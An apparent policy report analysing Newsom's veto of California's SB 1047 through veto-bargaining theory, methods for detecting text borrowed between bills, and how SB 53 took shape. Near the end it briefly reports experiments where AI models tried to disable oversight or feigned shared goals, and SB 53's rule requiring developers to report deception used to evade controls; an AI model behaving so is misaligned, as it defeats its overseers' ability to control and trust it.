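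The bargaining account requires that Congress had some hope of a signature when it passed a bill, while the blame game account requires that it was counting on a veto. Gilmour's *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes* compares the two using newspaper stories from the time of passage to see whether a veto was considered certain. It covers six Congresses between 1987 and 2000, all facing a president of the other party.

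Gilmour set aside minor vetoes and studied the remaining 78. Reporters had called 30 of them certain, the president had threatened another 17, and only 13 were uncertain. To check whether such predictions were reliable, he looked at 86 contested bills that became law. None had been called a certain veto, and only one had faced a veto threat. Gilmour judged that 28 of the 47 certain or threatened vetoes were probably deliberate provocations, on subjects such as the minimum wage and tax cuts.

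These figures are evidence against the idea that Congress regularly misjudges whether a president will sign, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that vetoes lead to bargaining. Legislators can be sure that the president will veto a bill and still not know how much they must change to get the next one signed. In 1995, Congress passed a spending bill that President Clinton was expected to veto. Gilmour classified that veto as certain, but *Congressional Quarterly* reported when the bill passed that a veto could open new negotiations.

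When a narrower law follows a veto, the narrowing alone doesn't show why the legislature passed the first bill. Gilmour points out that Congress can provoke a veto, let the public absorb it, and then pass a scaled-back version that the president will sign, which gives it "both a bill and an issue". He examined twelve cases in which the same president vetoed two bills on much the same subject, and in seven of them observers had foreseen both vetoes.

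### Waiting for a new executive

The Family and Medical Leave Act is the usual example of a bill passed to be vetoed, but it also shows how a vetoed bill can become law under a new president. The bill required larger employers to give workers unpaid leave for family or medical reasons. Congress passed it in 1990 despite a veto threat from President George H. W. Bush, and *The Washington Post* reported that Democrats expected his veto to help them in that year's elections. Congress passed another version in 1992, when the *Los Angeles Times* called a veto certain. The House votes, 237 to 187 and 241 to 161, were well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Bush vetoed both bills. Bill Clinton defeated him in November 1992 and signed the Act in February 1993.

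Supporters who wait for a new executive don't have to write a bill that the current one would accept, but their majority has to last until then, and they have no law in the meantime.

Accepting a compromise can also make a stricter law harder to pass later. In the example with the line, if the legislature settles for 5 with a wary governor, 5 becomes the status quo. A later, open governor at 6 is then only 1 away from existing law and will sign nothing stricter than 7. With no law in place, the same governor would have signed a bill at 10.

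If a governor vetoes a frontier AI bill, its supporters can take the proposal to a state with a different governor without waiting for an election. Supporters of a federal bill don't have this option because only the president can sign it.

### Overrides in California

Only an override would have saved SB 1047's text intact. Congress rarely overrides presidential vetoes, having done so for 111 of the 2,580 issued through the end of 2019, or about 4 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. The total includes "pocket vetoes", in which a president kills a bill by not signing it after Congress has adjourned and which Congress cannot override.

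Veto overrides are especially rare in California. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Legislature had not overridden a governor since around 1980. The bill had 30 votes in the 40-member Senate, where an override needs 27, but 48 in the 80-member Assembly, where it needs 54. Supporters would have had to win over at least six more Assembly members and persuade Democrats to defy a governor of their own party.

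A June 2026 review by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, found that overrides succeeded only where their supporters had enough votes. Kentucky requires only a simple majority, which let Republicans override almost all of their Democratic governor's vetoes. In Kansas, the opposition had a large enough majority to meet a higher threshold. California's Democrats held more than two-thirds of both houses in 2024, so a shortage of seats cannot explain the lack of overrides there. A more likely reason is that legislators need the governor's goodwill for their other bills.

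Nobody seems to have published a count of how many vetoed California bills are reintroduced. But an override is so unlikely that an author who wants the same governor to sign a law has little choice except to revise the bill.

### SB 1047 as a bargain

The blame account fits SB 1047 badly. The bill was prominent, and Newsom vetoed it five weeks before a presidential election, but he was not a candidate. Democrats controlled both houses and had no obvious reason to embarrass him. The Senate had first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, whereas Cameron expects a blame-game bill to pass narrowly on party lines. In August 2024 Wiener dropped the proposed regulator and the perjury penalty, which would make little sense if he had wanted a veto.

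Newsom had not publicly committed to a position on SB 1047 when it reached him, so the bill would fall into Gilmour's "uncertain" group. Gilmour also counts a veto as bargaining only if there is a second attempt at the legislation, and Wiener made one. By Gilmour's standards, the veto of SB 1047 is among the minority that bargaining can explain.

SB 1047 also fits much of Cameron's account. It was important enough to have persistent advocates, its author tried again, and the governor signed a milder text after a single veto. The account fits less easily with the fact that the governor and the legislature's majority belonged to the same party. Since 1950, presidents have vetoed about 3.5 bills per Congress when their own party controlled it and over 12 when it did not, excluding pocket vetoes and private bills. Bargaining theory explains the difference by smaller disagreements within a party,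 but California's Democrats were divided over AI.

The timing of the veto also appears to conflict with the theory, but the bargaining did not end with the session. The theory predicts that vetoes of important bills become less common as a session ends, because an executive gains nothing by holding out if no further offer is coming. SB 1047 reached Newsom at the very end of a two-year session, but he had more than two years left in office, and Wiener could introduce another bill within months.

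We can't tell from what followed whether Newsom's veto was strategic. A governor who vetoes a bill at 10 on the line from 0 to 10 and later signs one at 5 must have a favourite point of at least 2.5. If the veto was sincere, that point is also no higher than 5. It could be higher if the governor was holding out for a bill he liked better. Newsom's signature on SB 53 shows that he preferred that law to none, but he might have signed SB 1047 too if he had thought it was the last chance.

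The model leaves out some of what happened. Wiener made large concessions before the veto as well as after it, so the bill Newsom rejected was already a compromise. The model also puts their disagreement on a single line, which describes it poorly. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest models and might miss smaller, dangerous ones. Wiener could have responded with a broader bill, but SB 53 stayed focused on large developers, and Newsom signed it. Either scope mattered less to him than the message suggested, or he cared more about how demanding the duties were. Cameron and McCarty say it remains an open question how much veto bargaining changes when there is more than one dimension.

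The largest departure from Cameron's model is the expert report that Newsom commissioned between the two bills. In the model, the executive knows what he wants from the beginning, and only the legislature learns. Newsom said he lacked evidence and asked specialists to supply it. If he meant this, his own position may have changed, and the concessions in SB 53 may be only part of the reason he signed.

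Wiener could also have learned from the report what the governor would accept, without the need for another veto. Or Newsom may already have decided to sign something milder and wanted experts to justify the change. Comparing the report with both bills would help separate these possibilities. If Wiener dropped a duty that the experts had supported, bargaining is the more likely explanation. If he added one that they had proposed and SB 1047 had lacked, the report did more than help the two sides reach a deal.

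## How to tell whether a law borrowed from an earlier bill

A later law may resemble SB 1047 in its wording or only in the duties it imposes. Software is good at finding shared sentences, but a person has to read the texts to recognise a shared duty. Working out where that duty came from usually requires evidence from outside the texts.

### Matching text by computer

The main tool is local alignment, a method from genetics. In 1981 Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published an algorithm that finds similar stretches in two genetic sequences, even if one has extra or altered letters. It scores the best-matching passages and ignores the rest. This suits legislation, where a clause from a short bill can reappear in the middle of a long one.

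In their study of the Affordable Care Act, Wilkerson and colleagues used local alignment to trace "policy ideas", meaning provisions that give someone a legal power or duty. They divided each bill into sections, discarded pairs of sections that shared fewer than five runs of ten words, and scored the remaining pairs on how well their characters lined up. Human readers then judged whether the two passages in each of 3,400 matches contained the same idea.

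In tests, the researchers' cut-off score caught 97 percent of the shared ideas, but about a third of the matches above it were false. Most of the false matches were standard legal phrasing, and the team then worked on a better filter. In the final analysis, 312 of the Act's 432 substantive sections matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law on their own.

*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) applied the same algorithm to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015, comparing words instead of characters. Each matching word added 3 points to the score, each mismatched pair of words subtracted 2, and skipping a word subtracted 3, with a smaller deduction for each further word skipped in the same gap.

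The CalCompute clauses of the two California bills make a convenient example. The enrolled bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), refers to "a framework for creation of CalCompute". The enacted text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has "a framework for the creation of CalCompute". The program draws up a grid with a row for each word of the first phrase and a column for each word of the second, and fills it in from the top left. Each cell holds the best score for a match that ends with that pair of words, which is the highest of four numbers:

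- the score diagonally above and to the left, plus 3 if the two words match or minus 2 if they don't
- the score above, minus 3, which skips a word of SB 1047
- the score to the left, minus 3, which skips a word of SB 53
- zero, which abandons the match so that a new one can start

| SB 1047 (down), SB 53 (across) | a | framework | for | the | creation | of | CalCompute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
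| a | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| framework | 0 | **6** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| for | 0 | 3 | **9** | **6** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| creation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 | **9** | 6 | 3 |
| of | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | **12** | 9 |
| CalCompute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | **15** |

The program then finds the highest score in the grid and works back along the cells in bold to where the match began. Three matching words bring the score to 9, skipping "the" lowers it to 6, and three more matches raise it to 15.

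A score of 15 means little by itself. The median in the study by Linder and colleagues was 18, since almost any two bills share a few standard phrases. But the phrase comes from a 35-word sentence in SB 1047, which SB 53 repeats word for word, adding only "the". The whole sentence scores 102. Only about 0.6 percent of the bill pairs in the study scored over 100, and those pairs were very likely to appear together in lists of similar bills kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures. This is only a rough benchmark, because the study compared bills from different states, and two California bills will share more standard language.

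### What the scores miss

A low score doesn't show that two bills are unrelated. Linder and colleagues found that high scores were reliable but that most pairs of similar bills didn't get one. For example, SB 1047 and SB 53 both require a safety framework, and a reader would see the connection at once, but the bills define the framework differently. The longest run of words that the two definitions share is "means documented technical and organizational protocols", which scores 18, the median.

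Democratic bills also share less text across state lines than Republican bills do. Among pairs of bills from different states, 0.43 percent of Democratic pairs scored over 100, compared with 0.66 percent of Republican pairs. California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic legislatures, which is another reason to expect their AI laws to share little wording.

High scores can mislead too. Replacing "shall" with "may" turns a duty into an option but lowers the score by only five points. Both California bills use similar words to require developers to notify staff of their whistleblower rights, but only SB 1047 counted contractors as employees. The two bills also define artificial intelligence in the same 37 words, which score 111 points, more than the CalCompute sentence. But that definition closely follows one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published in 2023, so SB 53's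 drafters could have found it without SB 1047.

Researchers comparing bills try to filter out matching boilerplate. Linder and colleagues lowered a match's score if its vocabulary resembled that of 1,000 other matches chosen at random. Wilkerson and colleagues trained a program on examples of boilerplate, but they counted provisions that set up commissions, require reports or protect whistleblowers as boilerplate. Their filter could therefore discard SB 53's whistleblower rules and its CalCompute clause, which sets up a consortium to write a report.

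### Five categories of change

Because of these gaps, someone has to read the two texts side by side and sort each provision of SB 1047 into one of five categories.

| Category | Test | Example from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | The clause returns with only trivial edits | The CalCompute consortium |
| Same mechanism | The duty works in the same way but the wording is new | Developers must publish changes to their safety framework within 30 days |
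| Narrowed | The duty returns but covers less, demands less or costs less to break | The deadline for reporting incidents |
| Replaced by a substitute | A different mechanism does a similar job | A state department advises the Legislature on the FLOP threshold, instead of an agency resetting it |
| Dropped | Nothing in the later law does the job | The full shutdown capability |

If a provision fits more than one category, it goes in the one that describes the larger change. The whistleblower notice, for example, counts as narrowed even though much of its wording survives. A change in who the whole law covers counts once, rather than once for each duty it affects. Otherwise nearly all the safety framework duties in SB 53 would count as narrowed, because they apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

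Whether a provision was narrowed or substituted is a matter of judgement. The change to the FLOP threshold fits better as a substitute because the decision moved from an agency to the Legislature, though it could also be called a narrowing because a power to decide became a power to advise.

Narrowing can happen along five dimensions:

- Who is covered: SB 53 limits its main duties by the developer's revenue, which SB 1047 did not consider.
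- What is required: under SB 1047 the theft of a model's weights was reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if someone has died or been injured.
- When: the deadline for reporting an incident went from 72 hours to 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Who checks: SB 1047 required an outside auditor, while SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties.
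- What penalty: the maximum went from a percentage of the cost of a model's computing power to $1 million per violation.

A provision can become narrower in one respect and broader in another. SB 1047's percentage penalties would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat, whereas SB 53's smaller fine can apply when a developer fails to publish a document. SB 53 also has no minimum training cost, so it covers models that pass the FLOP threshold even if they were cheap to train. However, their developers have only light duties if their revenue is below $500 million.

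### The common-source problem

SB 1047 and the later laws share many elements with other documents. If one of those documents is older than SB 1047, it could be the source of what the bill and a later law have in common.

| Document | Date | Shared elements | Texts that could have drawn on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI | October 2023 | The 10^26 FLOP threshold | SB 1047 and the later laws |
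| Companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | From September 2023 | Published plans for assessing and reducing severe risks | SB 1047 and the later laws |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by 20 AI companies | May 2024 | Safety frameworks, and a pledge to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks | Later versions of SB 1047, and the later laws |
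| Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework, a proposal to lawmakers | 2025 | Published safety frameworks and whistleblower protections | Only the later laws |

Anthropic's proposal came too late to be a source for both SB 1047 and SB 53, but ideas from SB 1047 could have reached SB 53 through it. Anthropic told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in 2025 that it supported SB 53 after considering the lessons of SB 1047, and it criticised the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". SB 1047 may therefore have influenced the company mainly as an example of what to avoid.

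The most serious rival explanation for SB 53's safety framework requirement is that it came from the companies' own policies rather than from SB 1047. SB 53's findings state that the major developers already write and publish such frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many others already followed. A legislator could therefore have written the requirement without knowing of SB 1047.

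*Toward a Federal Framework*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the state and international frameworks evolved together. It compares six state bills, including SB 1047, with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them.

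CSIS doubts that the other frameworks copied the EU, since it considers the American executive order the first internationally influential document on the subject. It attributes the similarity to people and organisations that took part in several of the processes. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on the EU code and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Many of the same advocacy groups and companies were involved in both the United States and Europe, and state lawmakers coordinated with one another.

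This is a good explanation for what all nine have in common, but it doesn't rule out borrowing from SB 1047. A failed bill's ideas would also spread through shared participants, and CSIS doesn't trace who proposed which provision or compare wording. CSIS also suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on New York and Massachusetts, whose bills then moved quickly towards it, which is an example of one text directly influencing others.

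CSIS's comparison also shows why SB 1047's influence is hard to identify. The bill's most distinctive duties, such as the shutdown capability and the checks by cloud providers, went beyond anything EU legislators had considered. Finding them in later laws would have been the clearest sign of borrowing, but SB 53 and New York's law left them out, and most of what survived also appears elsewhere.

### Three features tested

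Both California bills refer to a model trained with a quantity of computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The executive order used the same phrase, and according to CSIS its threshold is still the reference point for most state bills. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number was well known by then, so the shared threshold is not evidence that SB 53 borrowed from SB 1047. A shared $100 million minimum training cost would be better evidence, because SB 1047 added that test and the order had no equivalent. SB 53 lacks it, but an early version of New York's RAISE Act included it.

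SB 1047 and New York's law both set a 72-hour reporting deadline, but this is weak evidence that New York borrowed from SB 1047. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a data breach, and a 2022 federal law sets the same limit for reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so anyone drafting a reporting rule could have chosen the number without reading SB 1047. SB 53 has different deadlines, so the 72-hour limit can't link it to SB 1047.

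The event that starts a reporting deadline is more revealing than the deadline's length. Under SB 1047, the 72 hours would have begun when a developer learned of an incident, or of "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. If another state's law used the same words, the match would be much less likely to be a coincidence.

The idea behind CalCompute, public computing power for researchers, also has older sources, including a federal task force's January 2023 recommendation for a National AI Research Resource. But the name CalCompute goes back at least to SB 294, Wiener's September 2023 outline. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, promoted CalCompute again in *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024) when Wiener introduced that bill.

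The clause's history also links SB 53 to the final version of SB 1047. An earlier version required the Department of Technology to hire consultants to create CalCompute, and the project was still assigned to that department when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill in June 2024. The enrolled bill gave the planning to a 14-member consortium in the Government Operations Agency, as SB 53 does.

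An early draft of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), even put the clause in the same section of the Government Code, 11547.6.1. In SB 1047, that section followed 11547.6, which created the Board of Frontier Models. SB 53 created no such board, so its drafters almost certainly started from the vetoed text.

The opening findings also suggest borrowing. Both bills say that AI could bring advances in "medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science". The list has no legal effect, and a drafter working from scratch would be unlikely to choose the same examples in the same order.

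CalCompute is good evidence of copying, but it puts no duties on AI developers. It shows that the drafters consulted SB 1047, which makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that they also took the safety duties from that bill.

### Evidence outside the text

Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that text matching cannot establish causality, so they looked for other evidence. The Affordable Care Act requires employers to give nursing mothers breaks to express milk, and the wording matched a failed bill by Representative Carolyn Maloney. Her website confirmed that she had worked with Senator Jeff Merkley to get a provision of their bill into the health care law.

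Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Economic Security California Action sponsored both. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee wrote that SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". That sentence appears in a discussion of which models and developers the bill covers, so it may not apply to every provision. But in the same analysis, the staff also wrote that SB 53 sets up a CalCompute consortium "like SB 1047", and that an earlier draft had required independent audits "like SB 1047".

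Anyone who compared only the two final texts would see that the audit requirement was dropped, but not that Wiener had tried to bring it back in a draft of the later bill.

Official statements about a law's sources are less reliable. SB 53's findings praise the governor's working group and don't mention SB 1047, but an author who wanted Newsom's signature would be expected to write them that way whatever text he had started from. Supporters of SB 1047 have the opposite incentive, to say that the new law borrowed from it. A drafter's account is more convincing if it gives credit that the drafter had a reason to withhold, or if an opponent confirms it.

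Borrowing by another state is harder to establish because the bills have different authors. Useful evidence would be testimony or interviews in which drafters name the texts they used, or an advocacy group's work on the bills in both states. Without such evidence, the best indication is an unusual phrase or combination of rules that the later law shares only with SB 1047.

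## From the veto to SB 53

In the year between the veto and Newsom's signature, SB 53 started with two parts of SB 1047, gained a full set of safety duties in July 2025, and lost several of them in the two weeks before the Legislature passed it. The experts Newsom had convened published their report during the same year. SB 53 therefore had two obvious sources, the vetoed bill and the report, and the order in which its provisions appeared helps show which parts came from which source.

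### The working group

In September 2024 Newsom asked three people to advise California on governing generative AI, including how to limit its serious risks: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had opposed SB 1047, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, so the bill's supporters could not count on the group to revive it.

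The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 comments, with academia, industry and civil society each sending at least a quarter of them. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June. It offered lawmakers principles for writing new legislation but took no position on any bill.

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. Bommasani and colleagues responded with a broader view of evidence. They argued that the science of testing AI models is immature, so policymakers should also use simulations and the history of other technologies, and need not wait for harm to occur. Their main examples were the tobacco and oil companies, whose own research had shown the dangers of their products while they told the public the science was uncertain, and the early internet, whose security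 flaws became much harder to fix once people depended on it.

Newsom's expert group also wrote that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic reported adding safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The group added several paragraphs of such evidence to its draft before publishing the final version. By June, the group had weakened one of Newsom's main objections to SB 1047.

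### What the experts recommended

On transparency, Bommasani and colleagues relied on an index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. Developers averaged 31 percent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 percent for disclosing the effects of their models after release. The experts wanted companies to disclose more about their data, safety practices, security, testing before release and downstream effects. They preferred public disclosure in most cases, because journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm. They cited SB 1047 as a proposal that would have made safety practices more transparent.

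The experts thought disclosure was not enough without outside evaluation, since developers can disclose only what they know. Outside testers are more numerous and varied than a developer's own, and they are financially independent of the developer. But the terms of service for many models let companies ban researchers who expose flaws. The experts wanted a legal "safe harbour" for testing in the public interest and a system for sharing the results with everyone affected. They also spoke well of third-party audits, but they did not propose that every developer hire an auditor each year, as SB 1047 would have required.

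They recommended an incident reporting system like those for aviation accidents and vaccine side effects. Developers would have to report incidents, and users could choose to. The list of reportable events would start narrow so that important reports didn't get lost among trivial ones, and the state could extend it later.

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. The experts pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. They suggested that lawmakers consider also protecting good-faith reports of risk. They took no position on whether to cover contractors, which they thought would improve accountability but raise companies' costs.

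The California Report on Frontier AI Policy cautioned against using company size to decide which companies a law covers. A small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model, while a large company in another industry might be covered just for experimenting with AI. The report accepted that a revenue test might suit a law meant to spare start-ups. It suggested that a threshold based on training compute (measured in FLOP), if lawmakers used one at all, might work best as a first filter. It also recommended that the state be able to replace whatever measure it chose, as well as change the number.

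### Starting with two parts of SB 1047

Wiener proposed SB 53 without waiting for the experts. Its February 2025 text mainly covered whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Newsom had not criticised either in his veto message, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 before Wiener added the more demanding provisions.

Both parts were in SB 53 before the working group published its draft, so they cannot have come from it. Some of SB 1047's vocabulary also seems to have carried over. An early version of SB 53 used "critical risk", which resembles SB 1047's "critical harm", while later versions used "catastrophic risk".

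Starting small also helped because Wiener already had a bill in the Assembly when the experts finished, and he could add the rest to it.

### The July version

He did so on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. Companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a safety framework, a transparency report on each new model, and their assessments of the risks from models they used internally. They would have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General, who could update the definition of a covered company by regulation. The text left the size of the penalties blank.

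Three weeks is a short time to write all this, but the speed is only weak evidence that Wiener's staff worked from SB 1047, because the draft report had been public for almost four months.

The bill then went to the Assembly privacy committee, whose chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was carrying her own bill on AI auditors, AB 1405. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the hearing on 16 July, sets out the amendments that Wiener agreed to make there:

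- From 2030, large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework, and whether it was clear enough for anyone to tell.
- The main duties would apply only to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Staff took the figure from Anthropic's transparency proposal.
- Frameworks would have to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a developer would have to report a model that crossed one for the first time.
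- Developers would have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but they would not need to have that ability, as they would have under SB 1047.
- If an incident posed an imminent danger, developers would have to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- A risk would count as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, instead of more than 100. Bauer-Kahan had asked Wiener at a hearing where the number 100 came from.
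- Penalties would range from $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that put people at serious risk.

The committee added the audits to Wiener's text of SB 53. Staff said they added them because the experts had stressed outside evaluation and because New York's legislature had just included audits in the RAISE Act. They also noted that SB 1047 had required audits. Staff chose 2030 as the start date because commenters on the experts' draft had said that the auditing industry was immature.

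Staff justified the revenue test by citing the experts' doubts about relying on FLOP alone. But revenue measures the company's size, which the experts had cautioned against using. The committee approved the amended bill 10 to 0.

### The last two weeks

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which chooses in private which of several hundred bills will reach the floor. The committee released SB 53 with amendments on 29 August, and the bill was amended again on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill again on 11 September. That committee's staff listed the main changes since July but did not identify which round of amendments each came from.

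Some of the largest cuts came in the first round. Transformer reported in early September that the audit requirement had been removed the week before and that the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. Jason Winshell of the SF Public Press dated the change in the rule on stolen model weights to 5 September.

The table compares the text after the July committee amendments with the final text. "Trade groups" means the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology associations that joined it in writing to the committee.

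| Provision | After the July amendments | Final text | Who had asked for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Not known |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million | Not known |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Not known; trade groups had asked for time to correct violations |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology advises the Legislature | Trade groups |
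| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on safety risks | Trade groups, in part |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Not known |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Trade groups wanted less detailed disclosure in general |
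| False statements about risk | Prohibited | Prohibited unless made reasonably and in good faith | Trade groups |

Developers also no longer had to disclose whether they could shut a model down or to report that a model had crossed a capability threshold. The final text barred cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

### Who asked for the cuts

The best evidence is a letter from the trade groups, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in July. The groups objected to letting the Attorney General redefine who was covered, and called the definitions of "catastrophic risk", "dangerous capability" and "critical safety incident" overlapping and confusing. The final text removed the Attorney General's power and merged the definition of "dangerous capability" into that of "catastrophic risk". The groups also wanted to exclude harm involving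 publicly available information, harm involving government operations, and harm to which a model had not materially contributed. The final text has a version of each exclusion, though the one for government covers only lawful federal activity.

The match is looser on contractors. The trade groups did not want the bill to call contractors employees, but they suggested a new term, "covered person", that would have included both. The final text left contractors out. As Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection staff pointed out, the bill therefore does not protect outside auditors or people hired to look for flaws in a model.

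The trade groups wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation. The July amendments had given developers 30 days to correct a first minor violation, with a maximum fine of $10,000 if they missed the deadline. The final bill is harsher on paperwork violations. It has no such grace period, and a late document could in principle bring a $1 million fine, although the amount must depend on how serious the violation is. The well-known cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million applied only to repeated violations that were knowing and dangerous, since the maximum for a first such violation was already $1 million.

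Raising the revenue threshold didn't satisfy the trade groups either. In both July and September, they argued that the bill should cover models based on their risk, regardless of the developer's size, and quoted the experts' report in support.

On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, separately asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, Transformer reported. The final bill, unlike the July text, lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal laws, regulations or guidance in place of the state's own rules if they are at least as strict. The change could be a partial response to OpenAI's request, but it leaves out the EU code, and nobody has published evidence that the request led to it.

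Nobody has said publicly who wanted the audits removed. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the SF Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to the trade group TechNet. Wiener said in an interview on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details, and his staff would not say who had asked for particular edits.

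Newsom's staff took part in the talks that produced the final text, so Wiener could find out what the governor would accept without risking a second veto.

The late amendments also added some duties. Under the July version, a company with less than $100 million in revenue would have had no duties. The final text requires every company that trains a frontier model to publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to review their safety framework every year, as SB 1047 would have.

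### Passage and signature

The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September by 57 votes to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047. The Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8. The Senate had passed the bill unanimously earlier in the year, but that version had almost none of the safety duties, so the eight votes against do not show that the late cuts reduced support for the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and in his statement he presented it as a way to protect Californians while pressing the federal government to set national standards.

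### SB 1047 cut down, or the report made law?

In September, committee staff wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and, in the next sentence, that it was much narrower than its predecessor. Sorting the bill's parts by source shows that each description fits some of them.

| Part of SB 53 | In SB 1047? | In the experts' report? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | Yes | No | SB 1047 |
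| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, but only after SB 53 had it | SB 1047 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Incident reports from developers | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Incident reports from the public | No | Yes | The report |
| Public report on each new model | Tests and records, but no such report | Yes | The report |
| Disclosures about internal use | Limits on internal use, but no separate disclosures | Yes, in general terms | The report |
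| Regular review of who is covered | Yes, with power to make changes | Yes | SB 1047, the report and the EU AI Act |
| Revenue threshold | No | Advised against in most cases | Anthropic's proposal |
| Independent audits, later removed | Yes | Yes, in general terms | The Assembly committee |

CalCompute is the clearest example of a provision SB 53 took from SB 1047, since its wording also comes from that bill. Several commenters on the draft report wanted more public computing power for researchers, but Bommasani and colleagues treated the subject as outside the report's scope.

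The factors the Attorney General had to consider when redefining who was covered point the other way. They included whether a company could tell before training that the rules would apply to it, how complicated that was to determine, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These correspond closely to determination time, measurability and external verifiability, three tests for a good threshold in the experts' report. The Secure AI Project, Thomas Woodside's group and a co-sponsor of the bill, told the committee that the match was deliberate.

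One kind of critical safety incident in SB 53 also seems to reflect the experts' report, which described several experiments in which models had tried to disable oversight or had pretended to share their developers' goals. The law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. SB 1047 did not define any incident this way.

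The safety framework is the most important provision and the hardest to trace to either SB 1047 or the experts' report. Until the late amendments, SB 53 used SB 1047's term for it, "safety and security protocol", which suggests that the drafters started from the old text. But SB 1047 also required developers to take reasonable care and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risks and to do what they describe, but it sets no standard for how safe they must be. This is much closer to the experts' emphasis on disclosure. The subject of the duty came from SB 1047, and the report probably influenced how demanding the duty was.

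However, Transformer judged that the report's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had rejected, with the notable exception of legal liability for harm. The experts knew SB 1047 and discussed it, so some of the bill's ideas could have reached SB 53 through them.

The EU AI Act is less visible in SB 53. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection staff first listed it among the bill's inspirations in July, adding that all three sources emphasised flexibility about whom the rules cover. They repeated the list in September without that remark. The EU's influence was therefore mainly on the Attorney General's power to change who is covered. SB 53's FLOP threshold is ten times the EU's. By September the Attorney General had lost that power, and all that remained of this flexibility was the department's yearly advice to the Legislature.

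The late amendments also brought back two SB 1047 exclusions that the July version lacked, one for publicly available information and one for harm that the model had not materially enabled. The trade groups had asked for them, but Wiener's staff already had wording for both in his bill from the year before.

Neither bargaining nor the experts' report alone explains SB 53. Following the experts' advice, Wiener added public incident reports and a transparency report for each model, neither of which was in SB 1047. But the bill dropped the requirement for an outside check, which the experts considered essential. Large developers only have to describe how they use outside evaluators, and they can comply by saying that they don't use any.

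## What SB 53 kept, weakened and dropped
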